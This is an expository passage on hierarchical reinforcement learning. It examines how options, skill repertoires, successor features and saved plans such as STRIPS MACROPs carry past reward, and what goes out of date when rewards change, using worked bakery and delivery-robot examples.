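The forward function F summarizes where the agent will go from state *s*, and the backward function B summarizes how state *s′* can be reached. Each policy is labeled with a list of numbers, *z*, and takes the action *a* that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z.

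When someone specifies a reward, the agent computes the label

z = Σ B(s′) r(s′)

and follows the policy with that label. To see why this works, multiply F by this *z*. The result is the sum of F · B(s′) × r(s′), or M multiplied by the reward, which is the policy's own value function. So the policy always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, and a policy that does this everywhere is optimal.

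Suppose the woman's B is (1, 0) for eating bread, (0, 1) for eating fish and (0, 0) for everything else. If bread is worth 1 and fish 0.6, her label is (1, 0.6), and the policy with that label goes to the bakery. When she hears about the bad flour, the label becomes (0, 0.6), and she follows a policy that goes to the fishmonger. As with successor features, she keeps predictions separate from rewards, but she has learned the features herself and has prepared a policy for every possible label.

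The guarantee requires the product of F and B to be exact, which is possible only if each label has as many numbers as there are states. Practical agents use far fewer, so different rewards can get the same label and therefore the same policy. In the example, a reward for sitting in the park gets the label (0, 0), which gives her no reason to go anywhere. What the agent learns to represent in B limits which rewards it can find good policies for, much as hand-picked features do.

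*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) questions the original claim in its title and proposes a "one-step" variant. This variant learns F and B from recorded transitions, including the action that came next in the recording. F then predicts what happens if the agent takes an action and afterwards follows the recorded behavior. This should be easier to learn than predictions for a range of changing policies, but it makes the agent more dependent on whoever or whatever produced the recording.

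That dependence could matter for humanoid robots. A humanoid robot following a random policy mostly falls over, so an engineer might add recordings of people walking, reaching and sitting down. The recordings need no reward labels, but the people in them were doing things they thought worth doing. If training keeps the robot's policies close to these movements, its skills will reflect what people judge worth doing, even though the robot has never received a reward.

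### Whether diversity is a judgment of worth

One objection to this approach is that it only replaces reward with another standard of worth. DIAYN keeps behaviour that is easy to recognize, eigenoptions follow the main directions in a map of the environment, and METRA favours behaviour that travels far. An agent trained with METRA might never learn to knead dough, because kneading takes skill but hardly moves anything far. The agent would then lack that skill, as it would if past reward had ruled it out.

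Each method has a standard that limits later choices, but that standard comes from the designers' judgment, like the choice of hallways as subgoals in the four rooms. The woman would have learned exactly the same walks if bread had been worthless throughout her first week in town, so her repertoire doesn't depend on past reward even in the broad sense.

The agent does learn values for the pseudo-reward while it trains, and these may be stored. They measure how recognizable a skill is or how far it takes the agent, so the agent can't use them to judge whether the skill is worth using.

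### Features chosen by hand

Another objection is that people often tell the agent which differences matter. In one DIAYN experiment, an ant had to visit five points in order, with a reward of 1 for each. The ant did better when its discriminator was given only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took it. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a way to add supervision. The designers knew that the task would involve going to places, and their choice of features reflected this.

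METRA partly answers this objection because it learns its map from camera images, without being given the robot's position. Park and colleagues still helped it by colouring the floor so that the robots could infer their location from the image. They also chose the size of the skill space for each body: two dimensions for the ant and the humanoid, four for the four-legged robot, and 24 separate skills for a robot arm in a kitchen.

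The objection is strongest when the designers' choice anticipates the task. If a simulated ant learns to move its centre of mass and then has to walk to five points, its earlier training has given it information about what will be rewarded. Scores from such experiments overstate what the agent could have done without that information, but they don't show that it stored any reward of its own.

### Reward in the chooser

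The main objection here is that the skills still need a chooser, which is usually trained with reward. In the ant's five-point task, a chooser picked a new DIAYN skill every 100 steps and learned from the task reward which to pick. Park and colleagues likewise froze METRA's skills and trained a chooser to select among them. For the humanoid, the chooser picked a direction every 50 steps and received a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all five tasks of this kind. But each chooser had learned from past reward which skills to use, as the player in the option keyboard does.

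So learning skills without reward doesn't by itself remove stored value from the choice among them. It does, however, make it possible to remove it from the chooser as well. Once METRA has a map, an agent that has to reach a goal *g* can compute its skill directly:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

This is the direction from the current state to the goal. The woman sees on her map that the bakery is to the east and uses her skill for going east. She doesn't need to have been rewarded for going there before.

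Park and colleagues tested this on five goal-reaching tasks, with no further training. In the walking and running tasks, the agent recomputed its direction at every step. In the kitchen task, it picked one skill at the start and kept to it. On all five tasks, METRA did better than DIAYN, another skill-learning method and LEXA, which trains a separate policy for reaching goals.

This agent seems to be a counterexample to the claim that stored value is necessary. It learns its repertoire of skills and the policy inside each one without task reward. Each skill stops on a fixed schedule, and the agent chooses among skills by applying a formula to a map of distances. None of these four parts contains a judgment learned from past task reward. The map can become outdated if a street closes, but not if the price or quality of bread changes.

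However, the agent can only do tasks in which someone gives it a state to reach, and the formula can't be used to compare a small loaf nearby with a large one across town. A forward-backward agent can in principle make such comparisons because it accepts any reward, but its guarantee holds only for representations more exact than a practical agent can learn.

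## The view that the set of skills records past judgments

Unlike METRA, most agents get their skills by keeping behaviour that once solved a problem or by copying someone who was trying to get something done. A planner can recalculate what each of those skills is worth today, but it can only choose among the skills that were kept or copied. If the woman has spent years going out hungry, she may know eleven walks to food shops and none to the library. When she wants a book, she can't find a way to the library by planning over those eleven walks, however carefully she does it.

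On this view, the set of skills is stored value in the broad sense. How much it matters depends on where the skills came from and what the agent can do besides use them.

### Saved plans in STRIPS

The question came up long before anyone had defined options. In the early 1970s a group at Stanford Research Institute programmed a mobile robot to push boxes from room to room. Its planner, STRIPS, took a goal written as a logical statement, such as "some box is in room 1", and searched for a sequence of actions that would make the statement true. It had a description of what each action required, which facts the action made true and which it made false. If the only box was in room 2, the plan was to go through the door and push the box back.

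Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended STRIPS so that it could save a finished plan and use it later as a single step. The program first replaced the particular boxes, doors and rooms with variables, so that a plan for one box would work for others. They called the result a macro operator, or MACROP. STRIPS also recorded which facts each step supplied to later steps, so it could work out what had to be true for the robot to start partway through. A robot already in the room with the box could skip the first step of the plan above. A MACROP is much like an option, with conditions for starting, a way of behaving and a point where it ends.

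Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five problems in a row, with and without saved plans. The table gives the total time in minutes and seconds, and the number of points in the search STRIPS considered.

| Problem | Time without MACROPs | Time with MACROPs | Search points without | Search points with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:05 | 3:05 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 3:54 | 33 | 9 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 6:34 | 22 | 14 |
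| 4 | 14:09 | 4:37 | 51 | 9 |
| 5 | not solved | 9:13 | not solved | 14 |

The second problem closely resembled the first, and the saved plan cut the time by more than half. The third required the robot to open a closed door, which no saved plan covered, and the time saved was small. The fifth took eleven actions. The robot had to cross several rooms, open a door on the way and push together two pairs of boxes, and STRIPS could solve it only by joining two MACROPs from earlier problems.

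STRIPS had no reward and stored no values. A MACROP records only that someone once asked for a goal, such as two boxes side by side, and that a certain sequence of actions would achieve it. If reaching a goal counts as a reward, the set of skills depends on past reward in the broad sense, because different problems would have produced different MACROPs.

STRIPS sometimes reused an old plan without its original purpose, though. In the third problem, it took a MACROP for moving between rooms and pushing boxes together, and kept only the part for moving between rooms because the new goal didn't require the pushing. An agent that can separate its skills into parts like this is less tied to its past goals than one whose skills are indivisible.

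### The utility problem

STRIPS deleted a MACROP when a newer one contained it, so only two of the five remained. In a further series of eight problems, a single plan of 19 actions replaced the seven before it. But most saved plans are not contained in another plan. Fikes and colleagues warned that a program that learns plans must also be able to discard them, or it will accumulate more than it can handle. They suggested counting how often the program used each plan and discarding those it rarely used, but did not try this.

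However, every saved plan, or macro, adds an option at every point of a search. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, note that macros increase the number of branches and can make a problem solver much slower. Suppose a search can try four actions at each point and the shortest solution takes six of them, so there are 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences of that length. Adding four macros doubles the choices at each point. There are then 8³, or 512, sequences to try if the macros shorten the solution to three choices, but 8⁶, or 262,144, if they do not shorten it at all. By this count, macros reduce the search only when they shorten the solution to fewer than four choices.

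So a program has to select. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, presented MORRIS, a problem solver that measures how useful each fragment of a plan is. MORRIS keeps a fragment if it uses the fragment often or if the fragment helped with a difficult part of a problem. The woman would keep her walk to the bakery under the first rule because she takes it every day. She would keep the back-street route to the hospital under the second because it took her an hour to work out, even though she has needed it only once.

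Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, give a general condition for learned rules that guide a search. Over time, the benefit of applying a rule must exceed the work of checking whether it applies. Suppose a rule saves 50 steps on the one problem in twenty where it applies, and the check takes 3 steps on every problem. Over twenty problems the rule saves 50 steps but the checks take 60, so the program is better off without it. Researchers came to call this the utility problem.

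A judgment of this kind concerns search effort, not reward. The bakery walk is kept as a skill because it saves the woman thinking, and it would do so however the bread tasted. But how often a skill saves effort depends on how often the agent has wanted what the skill leads to. The woman took the walk every day because the bread was good, so the count of how often she used it partly reflects the bread's value. That count will stay high for some time after the bread has gone bad.

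The results of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) on the options framework do not depend on any particular solution to the macro-utility problem, and they do not rule any out. Their theorems describe what an agent can do with a given set of skills, and they hold whether those skills were learned from reward or generated at random.

### Subgoals from successful runs

An agent that learns by trial and error has a record of where it went and how that turned out, though it has no finished plans to save. In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) used such records to find subgoals, which are states that the agent often visits on successful runs but not on unsuccessful ones. The agent then learns an option for reaching each subgoal.

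Suppose the woman has gone out on ten mornings. She brought home bread on six, fish on three and nothing on one. The table shows on how many mornings she passed each place.

| Place | Bread (6) | Fish (3) | Nothing (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Corner | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Bridge | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If only bread counts as success, the best subgoal is the bridge, because she crossed it on every successful morning and on no other. If only fish counts, the best subgoal is the square, and if any food counts, it is the corner. She would therefore learn a different skill from the same ten mornings depending on what she wanted at the time.

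The method scores states right beside the goal at least as highly as the doorway or bridge that leads to it, so an engineer has to exclude those states by hand. It also has difficulty when several good routes lead to the goal, because there may be no place along the way that all the successful runs pass through.

Simsek et al. (2005) list other criteria that researchers have proposed. Some also depend on reward, such as whether reward rises steeply at a state, or whether a stretch of behaviour recurs in the solutions to several tasks. Another criterion, whether a state lies between densely connected regions, requires only a map of the environment.

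The finished skills may not show which criterion produced them. In the four-rooms world, connectivity and success could easily both pick out the doorways. An experimenter could separate the two criteria by putting the goal in the room where the agent starts. Successful runs would then not need to pass through a doorway, so a method that compares successes with failures would have no basis for selecting one, but a method based on connectivity would still do so. An option for reaching a doorway therefore records that something beyond it was once worth having only if the option came from comparing successes with failures.

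### Subtasks that keep the real reward

In these methods, past reward may determine where a skill ends, but the agent then learns the shortest route there. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) let reward influence the route as well. They train each option on the main task's reward plus a value for the state in which the option stops. The agent then learns a model of the option and plans with it. They call this sequence STOMP, for subtask, option, model and planning.

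The stopping value needs some care. If it were simply the agent's current estimate of how good the state is, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new. So each subtask raises the importance of one feature of the state. The agent's estimate of a state's value is a weighted sum of features:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

where xⱼ(s) is the amount of feature *j* in state *s* and wⱼ is its current weight. These weights apply to the value of a state, unlike the weights in successor features, which apply to the reward for a single step. The stopping value for the subtask about feature *i* is

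zᵢ(s) = v(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The second term removes the feature's usual contribution, and the third adds it back with a different weight, w̄ᵢ. Sutton and colleagues call w̄ᵢ the bonus weight and define it as one of the largest values wᵢ has had.

Suppose the baker goes away every August and a bad substitute takes over. The feature "at the bakery door" has a weight of 0.9 for most of the year and 0.3 in August, and the feature "in the sun" has a weight of 0.1. On a sunny August morning, the woman's estimate for the bakery door is 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. The stopping value for the bakery subtask is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.0. At the fishmonger's door the bakery feature is 0, so the stopping value there equals her ordinary estimate. The option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the value of continuing the subtask.

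Sutton and colleagues see training a skill on a judgment the agent no longer holds as the point of the method. If a feature's weight never changed, the agent could learn its contribution to value once and planning would never have to revise it, so an option for reaching that feature would be of no use to the planner. If the weight does change, the agent can learn the option in advance and have it ready when the weight is high again. In August the woman practises getting to the bakery as though the bread were good, so that she already knows how to get there in September.

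The bonus weight is about as explicit a record of past worth as a repertoire could have, because the agent once used this number as a value and kept it after its estimate changed. But the planner doesn't use the weight to choose among options. It compares them by their models and by the current values of the places where they end, so in August it can decide not to choose the bakery option. The high weight from earlier in the year affects only whether she has that option and how it behaves.

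In their experiments, however, Sutton and colleagues set the bonus weights by hand and did not test an agent that takes them from its own changing estimates.

### Two rooms and a field of penalties

Their first experiment used a 72-cell grid world with two rooms and a hallway cell between them. The agent started in one room, and the goal was in the other. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, each step in a region between the start and the hallway earned −1, and all other steps earned 0. The best route went around the penalties and, with γ at 0.99, was worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

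Sutton and colleagues compared two options for reaching the hallway. The reward-respecting option, with a bonus weight of 1, went around the penalties, while the other took the shortest path, straight through them. They gave a planner accurate models of the four single actions, either alone or with one of these options. They then counted how many times the planner looked ahead with a model before its estimate for the starting cell became correct.

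The planner found the best policy in every case. Compared with using single actions alone, it was much faster with the reward-respecting option and slower with the shortest-path option. The extra option gave the planner five choices to evaluate in each state instead of four, which is the utility problem on a very small scale. Sutton and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of the delay. The other is that a path through the penalties is rarely part of a good plan.

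They then varied the bonus weight:

| Bonus weight | What the option does | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the penalties; in the second room, tends more towards the goal than the hallway | Fastest at first, held back later |
| 1 | Avoids the penalties on the way to the hallway | Much faster than with single actions |
| 10 | Falls between the options for 1 and 100 | Keeps the advantage |
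| 100 | Takes shortest paths to the hallway, through the penalties | Slow, as with the shortest-path option |

The discount rate explains much of this. When γ is 0.99, each step of delay reduces the bonus's discounted value by 1%. With a bonus of 1, a ten-step detour reduces the return by about 0.1, far less than a single penalty. With a bonus of 100, each extra step reduces it by about 1, as much as a step through the penalties, so a shortcut through them can give a higher return.

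The size of the remembered judgment therefore matters as well as its direction. If an agent took its bonus weights from its own history, it would have to guard against brief overestimates. Suppose the woman once went two days without food and for an hour set the weight of the bakery door at 100. An option trained with that weight would take her across a busy road to the bakery, even long after she had stopped caring that much. The definition allows the agent to use a typical high value instead of the highest on record, which would make this less likely.

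### Which options help a planner most

The second experiment used a larger world with four rooms and unreliable moves. The goal was in the lower right room, and there were penalties in the lower left. Sutton and colleagues trained one reward-respecting option for each of the four hallways, with a bonus weight of 1. They compared these with four shortest-path options to the same hallways, four eigenoptions, and four options from option-critic. Eigenoptions follow the layout of the environment and ignore reward, while option-critic learns its options from the task reward without subgoals. In every case, the planner could also use single actions.

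Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions, and the option-critic options. Planning with single actions alone was slower at first than planning with eigenoptions, but it ended slightly ahead of every other method. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final lead may mean little, because they measured the planner's own estimate of the starting cell's value, and many of these estimates ended slightly above the highest value any policy could achieve.

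Option-critic came last, even though reward shapes its options more thoroughly than any of the others. Sutton and colleagues found that its agent had learned to reach the goal reliably, but had learned good behaviour only in the states it usually passed through. Elsewhere its options often looked random. The planner sampled states from the whole grid, so it often reached states where the options were poor. Option-critic might have ranked higher with a planner that concentrated on states near good routes. Sutton and colleagues also point out that option-critic does not give each option its own stopping value, so it rarely learned four distinct and useful options.

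So past reward does not by itself make a repertoire good for planning. How the reward is used also matters, and in this comparison two kinds of option that ignored reward did better than one that depended on it entirely. The reward-respecting options also had the advantage of being tested on the same reward they were trained on. A fair test of whether they prepare the agent for change would have to change the weights.

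The experimenters chose the four hallways as the features that would have options, so the experiments left open which features should have one. Sutton and colleagues propose that the agent should eventually decide this from experience. In their proposal, how well planning works would influence which option models the agent uses and which features get options, and the usefulness of features would influence which ones it constructs. They call this scheme Oak, for "options and knowledge", and admit that it needs methods nobody has invented yet. Sutton continued the idea in a 2025 proposal, now spelled OaK. Such an agent would have to solve Minton's problem for itself. Its set of skills would then reflect past value through both the bonus weights and the selection of features, since a feature that had never been useful would not have an option.

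### Skills taken from other people's behaviour

An agent can also extract skills from recordings of what others did. The recordings might show people steering a robot arm around a kitchen and include no rewards. SPiRL, a well-known method that Pertsch, Lee and Lim introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to compress short stretches of recorded action into codes and to turn the codes back into action, so that each code stands for a skill. It also learns a skill prior, which gives the probability that the people in the recordings would have used each skill in a given state.

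When the agent later learns a new task, its chooser receives the task reward minus a penalty for departing from the prior:

reward − α × KL( π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s) )

Here π(z | s) is the probability that the chooser picks skill *z* in state *s*, p(z | s) is the probability under the prior, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice among skills with values Q(z), the best chooser picks each skill with a probability proportional to

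p(z | s) × exp( Q(z) / α )

Suppose the woman has just arrived in town and has recordings of her neighbours, who go to the bakery on 80% of mornings and to the fishmonger on 20%. If both walks are worth the same to her, she will also go to the bakery 80% of the time. With α at 0.1, she will go to each equally often if the walk to the fishmonger is worth 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, more than the walk to the bakery.

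In this formula the prior has the same effect as adding α × log p(z | s) to the value of each skill. The record of how often the neighbours walked to the bakery therefore affects her choice as a stored value would, although no one has stored a value for that walk. If she finds the bread disappointing, her estimate Q, which is learned from reward, falls and eventually outweighs the prior, but the prior itself doesn't change unless someone retrains it on new recordings.

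OPAL, also from 2020, extracts skills from recordings for agents that have to learn a task from recorded data, without acting. It deliberately restricts such an agent to skills that resemble the recorded behaviour, so that the agent is less likely to rely on actions whose results aren't in the recordings and which it can't test. The restriction also limits the agent to the range of behaviour of whoever made the recordings.

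*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025) applies a related idea to autoregressive models, which predict each item in a sequence from the ones before it, as language models do. A second network learned to steer the internal activity of such a model, and its settings came to correspond to long, meaningful stretches of behaviour, each with a learned rule for when to stop. These skills came from the behaviour that the model had learned to predict. The researchers used reward only afterwards, to train the choice among the skills.

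Before the agent starts on its task, these repertoires contain nothing from its own history of reward. Like the recordings used to train humanoid robots, they reflect what other people thought worth doing. Unlike a designer who chooses doorways as subgoals, the neighbours weren't designing anything, and perhaps nobody ever judged that newcomers should know the way to the bakery. The agent also can't recover the neighbours' reasons for going there. They may have wanted bread, or no other shop may have been open at seven.

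### If single actions stay available

A defender of fresh choice can answer that all this is harmless as long as the agent keeps its single actions. Options can't raise the highest value the agent could achieve, because it carries them out through single actions. They can't lower that value either if the single actions are still available, because the agent can ignore its options. But restricting the agent to a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, as Klissarov and colleagues note.

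The exclusion can keep an agent from reaching a better outcome. Suppose the woman has only her two walks, and the better one, to the bakery, is worth 0.53. A café worth 0.90 then opens two steps from her door. With single steps she could get 0.9² × 0.90, or 0.73. With her two walks she can get at most 0.53, even with a perfect model and up-to-date values. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a skill for opening doors, which spares the agent from learning the hand movements. If a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, an agent with only the fixed skill may never get through.

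Restoring the single actions removes this limit, which refutes the strongest form of the view, that a repertoire fixes what an agent can achieve. It does not refute the weaker form, that a repertoire affects whether an agent finds a good policy it is able to carry out. STRIPS had the same basic actions with and without its MACROPs, so the plan for the fifth problem existed in both cases, but STRIPS found it only when it had saved the right pieces from earlier problems.

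The same bias makes plans that the repertoire doesn't favour harder to find. If the woman wants to find the library, her eleven walks to food shops may slow her down, because she has to consider and reject each of them at every corner. Someone with no learned walks would have fewer options to consider. In the two-room experiment, the bias only delayed the planner, which still found the best policy. In a world too large to search completely, the agent may run out of time before it finds the best policy.

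For agents that learn by trial and error, the effect works through exploration. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in the four-rooms world, with the start in the upper left room and the goal near the lower right corner. They first questioned whether options deserve the credit they usually get. In much earlier work, an agent discovered subgoals partway through learning and then trained its options with experience replay, which reuses stored experience to update values, so the agents with options also got extra practice.

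To separate the effect of options from the effect of replay, Jong and colleagues let three agents learn in the same way for 20 episodes. The first agent then continued as before. The second received options for reaching the doorways and trained them by replay. The third created no options and used the same number of replay updates on its ordinary values. Over 50 runs, the two agents that used replay improved equally and did markedly better than the first, so replay accounted for the whole gain in this task.

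Jong and colleagues describe a similar check that McGovern and Barto had run on their own method. Replay spread over the whole task did worse than the same number of updates spent on learning options. But when the agent replayed only experiences from states where the new option could have started, it benefited as much as it did from learning the option, even though it never created the option. Finding the subgoal may have been useful mainly because it identified which experiences to replay.

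In another experiment, Jong and colleagues gave an agent the right subgoals from the start and had it learn the options while it learned the task. It did much worse than an agent with only single actions. The options seemed to hurt performance by distorting early exploration. Jong and colleagues had expected that the cause might instead be the changes in the options during learning, since a skill is hard to evaluate while its behavior keeps changing.

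Such a distortion can be large. Before an agent has found any reward, all its values are equal, and it picks at random. Suppose it has four single actions and four options that last ten steps on average. Half of its choices are then options, but they take up about 91% of its time. If the options all lead to doorways, the agent will rarely visit the corners. It can still reach every cell, and its policy can eventually be as good as any other, but it collects its first evidence mainly in the places its skills were made for.

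How much a repertoire helps or hurts also depends on how closely new problems resemble the old ones. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed environments with predictable moves and rare rewards. They found that skills improve learning less when solutions are less compressible, which roughly means that the solutions have few pieces in common. In a town where every errand begins by crossing the same bridge, knowing how to walk to the bridge helps the woman with all of them, even though she first learned it to buy bread. If each errand takes a different route, the skills she learned buying bread mostly give her more to search through.

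## What goes out of date when the reward changes

Past reward can affect the values an agent compares when choosing a skill, how it carries out the skill, when it ends the skill, and which skills it has. When the reward changes, some of these may go out of date while others remain as useful as before, as a small worked example shows.

A delivery robot starts every trip at the same depot. Skill A takes it to place A in three steps, and skill B takes it to place B in two. Arriving at A pays 10, arriving at B pays 6, and either arrival ends the trip. No other step pays anything, and γ is 0.9. Under the definition of value that Sutton and colleagues use, discounting starts with the second step, so the skills are worth

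A: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

B: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

The robot therefore chooses A. Then the reward at A falls to 2. Skill A is now worth 0.9² × 2, or 1.62, and the robot should switch to B.

### Three choosers after a pay cut

Suppose first that the chooser reads stored option values, always takes the highest, and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each trip to A moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards 1.62:

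| Trips to A since the cut | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value of skill A | 8.10 | 7.45 | 6.87 | 6.34 | 5.87 | 5.45 | 5.06 |

After five trips the value is still just above 5.4, so the robot makes a sixth before it switches. Each of the six trips was worth 3.78 less than a trip to B, a total loss of 22.68. With a learning rate of 0.5 the robot would switch after one trip, and with a rate of 0.01 it would need 54. If the reward varies by chance, though, a high rate makes the stored value swing with each lucky or unlucky trip.

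A planner with an ordinary option model does no better here. All the reward arrives while the option is running, as with the roll the woman ate at the bakery, so the planner calculates a value of 8.1 however often it recalculates. If it relearns the reward part of the model from its own trips at a rate of 0.1, its estimates follow those in the table and it also makes six more trips to A.

Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Universal Option Models*, note that planning with the usual model "has to start from scratch" when the reward changes. They replace its reward part with a count of the states the option passes through:

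R(s, o) = Σ u(s, s′) r(s′)

Here u(s, s′) is the discounted number of times the option is in state *s′* before it stops, and r(s′) is the expected reward for the next step from there. Skill A passes through the depot and two other cells, with counts of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Only the step out of the last cell gives a reward. When that reward is cut from 10 to 2, the planner has to change only r(s′) for that cell, and the reward part falls from 0.81 × 10 to 0.81 × 2.

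They tested their model in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Four kinds of unit moved in the same way, but the same ground could be worth 1 to one unit and −1 to another. Over 30 runs, the model's estimates of each unit's expected return became accurate faster than those of an earlier model, which stores the expected return from each option directly.

The third chooser uses successor features. Its two features are arriving at A and arriving at B, so its predictions are (0.81, 0) for skill A and (0, 0.9) for skill B. When a dispatcher sends the new weights, 2 and 6, the robot computes values of 1.62 for skill A and 5.4 for skill B and goes to B on its next trip.

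If the robot instead has to learn the weight for A from its own trips, again at a rate of 0.1, the weight must fall from 10 to below 6.67 before B looks better. That takes six trips, as many as the cached chooser needed, so separating predictions from rewards does not by itself make the robot switch sooner.

The separation is more useful if the agent can learn the two parts at different speeds. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) recommends this for changing rewards. The agent learns its successor features slowly and accurately, since they stay the same, and tracks the reward separately.

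### When the news comes halfway

Now suppose the robot has already taken the first step of skill A when the dispatcher's message arrives. Two steps remain, so carrying on is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. Turning back and going to B takes three steps and is worth 0.9² × 6, or 4.86.

As in the example of the walk to the bakery, an agent that compares current values at every step turns back, while one with a learned stopping rule probably carries on. When the reward at A was 10, carrying on from this cell was worth 9, so the second agent learned not to stop there.

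The pinball experiment by Ammoura and colleagues, which compared fixed and gap-based switching costs, also had a third group, whose cost depended on how long an option had been running. After the goal moved, that group reached it in 15% of the first ten episodes, about as rarely as the fixed-cost group. With γ at 0.999, every run in all three groups eventually recovered, so the outdated stopping rules caused at most a delay.

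In a separate test, Ammoura and colleagues left the goal in place and changed the obstacles, blocking the route the agents had learned. The fixed-cost agents still reached the goal in 87% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% after the goal moved. The two changes may not have been equally difficult, but when only the route is blocked, what the agent has learned about the reward's location is still correct.

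### When the pay goes back up

The reward at A now returns to 10. With the new weight, the successor-feature chooser goes back to A at once. The cached chooser has stored values of 5.06 for A and 5.4 for B, so without exploration it never goes back. Every trip to B brings exactly the predicted reward, so there is no prediction error to change its choice.

If the robot explores on one trip in ten, picking either skill with equal probability, it will visit A about once in twenty trips. The first visit raises the stored value to 5.37 and the second to 5.64, so the robot needs about forty trips on average to recover, compared with six after the reward was cut.

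### What a perfect chooser leaves unrepaired

Better learning or new weights can fix all these mistakes in the chooser. But even if the chooser always has the correct value of both skills, the robot can still do worse than it should.

A shorter route to A goes through a corridor and takes two steps. When the robot learned skill A, entering the corridor carried a penalty of 5, so the short route was worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, and the robot learned to take the long route. The penalty has since been removed, and the short route would now be worth 9. Skill A still follows the long route, so the chooser correctly values it at 8.1 and picks it.

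The robot loses only 0.9 per trip by taking the detour, but the loss recurs, and after 26 trips it exceeds what the robot lost to the outdated value in the six trips after the reward was cut. The robot has no sign of a problem, because its estimate of 8.1 matches what it receives. An option trained to take the shortest path wouldn't have this fault, but the reward-respecting options that helped a planner most in the four-rooms comparison would, because they learn to go around penalties.

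A chooser can avoid the detour if it can also choose single actions. The robot could then step into the corridor and start skill A there, if that skill can start there. Generalized policy improvement could find the same route by computing that this step, followed by skill A, is worth 9, but it would need accurate predictions for a step that skill A never takes from the depot.

The other failure involves a new place, C, which is four single actions from the depot and gives a reward of 20. A skill for going there would be worth 0.9³ × 20, or 14.58, but neither of the robot's skills stops at C. New weights can't help, because even if the dispatcher adds a feature for arriving at C and gives it a weight of 20, the prediction for that feature is 0 under both skills.

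The robot could reach C using single actions, but it would still have to find the way. If it has four possible moves in each cell and only one sequence of four moves leads to C, a random attempt of four moves has a 1 in 256 chance of reaching it. A planner with a map and the new reward could work out the route without trying moves at random.

### Finding the fault

Alegre and colleagues prove a result that can reveal when an agent's stored policies are insufficient. The agent first trains its chooser until it can't improve any further. It then asks, for each single action in each state, whether taking that action once and afterwards continuing as before would be better than what it does now:

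A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

If this quantity is positive anywhere, the agent can't produce that action by combining its policies and needs a new policy. The theorem is about the option keyboard, but a similar check works for the robot. At the depot, the step into the corridor gives 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = 0.9, which is positive, so the check detects the detour.

C is harder to detect. After one step towards it, the robot's skills still lead only to A or B, so the check does not detect C. The result becomes positive only for the last step, which gives a reward of 20, while the skills could bring at most 10 from the same cell. The robot would have to run the check in that cell, which its skills may never visit.

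An agent that performs poorly after a change in reward may already have the skill it needs but fail to select it. Behavioral foundation models are agents that learn a large range of policies in advance and select one when they receive a task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) cites evidence that such an agent may have strong policies and still select one that is far from the best for the task. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) proposes searching the existing policies for a better one over a few episodes. If the search succeeds, the poor results came from the selection, and the agent didn't need new skills.

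Training a skill on the new reward can correct a fault in the skill, but it can also destroy what the skill already does well. *ADEPT* (2026) describes a policy for grasping, lifting and turning objects. When the researchers trained it directly on a new task, its success rate at repositioning objects fell to 0% within a few updates. They attribute the collapse to the change in reward, new kinds of observation, poor value estimates and the large policy updates that followed. A lower learning rate for the policy prevented it. Careless retraining could likewise leave the delivery robot unable to reach A, which is much worse than a one-step detour.

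### Tests that come close to isolating one part

A clean experiment would change the reward, then update one part of the agent while freezing the others. Most published experiments let several parts learn at once, but a few come close to this design.

*Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (Sargent, Barry and colleagues, 2022) compared agents that could repeat a move up to seven times. One agent stored values, while another stored predictions of which states it would visit and learned the rewards separately. The two learned at the same rate until the reward moved after 10,000 episodes. In the hardest of three mazes, the agent with predictions then relearned about 3.5 times faster than the next fastest agent. Sargent and colleagues explain that the agents with stored values kept returning to the old location, which made them less likely to find the new one. This is good evidence that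 the stored values caused the delay, though a repeated move is a much simpler skill than most options.

Predictions can go out of date too, when the agent responds to the new reward by changing its policy. Suppose the robot stores only one prediction, for its current policy. While it goes to A, the prediction is (0.81, 0). Once it switches to B, the correct prediction is (0, 0.9), which the robot has to learn even though the prediction contains no reward.

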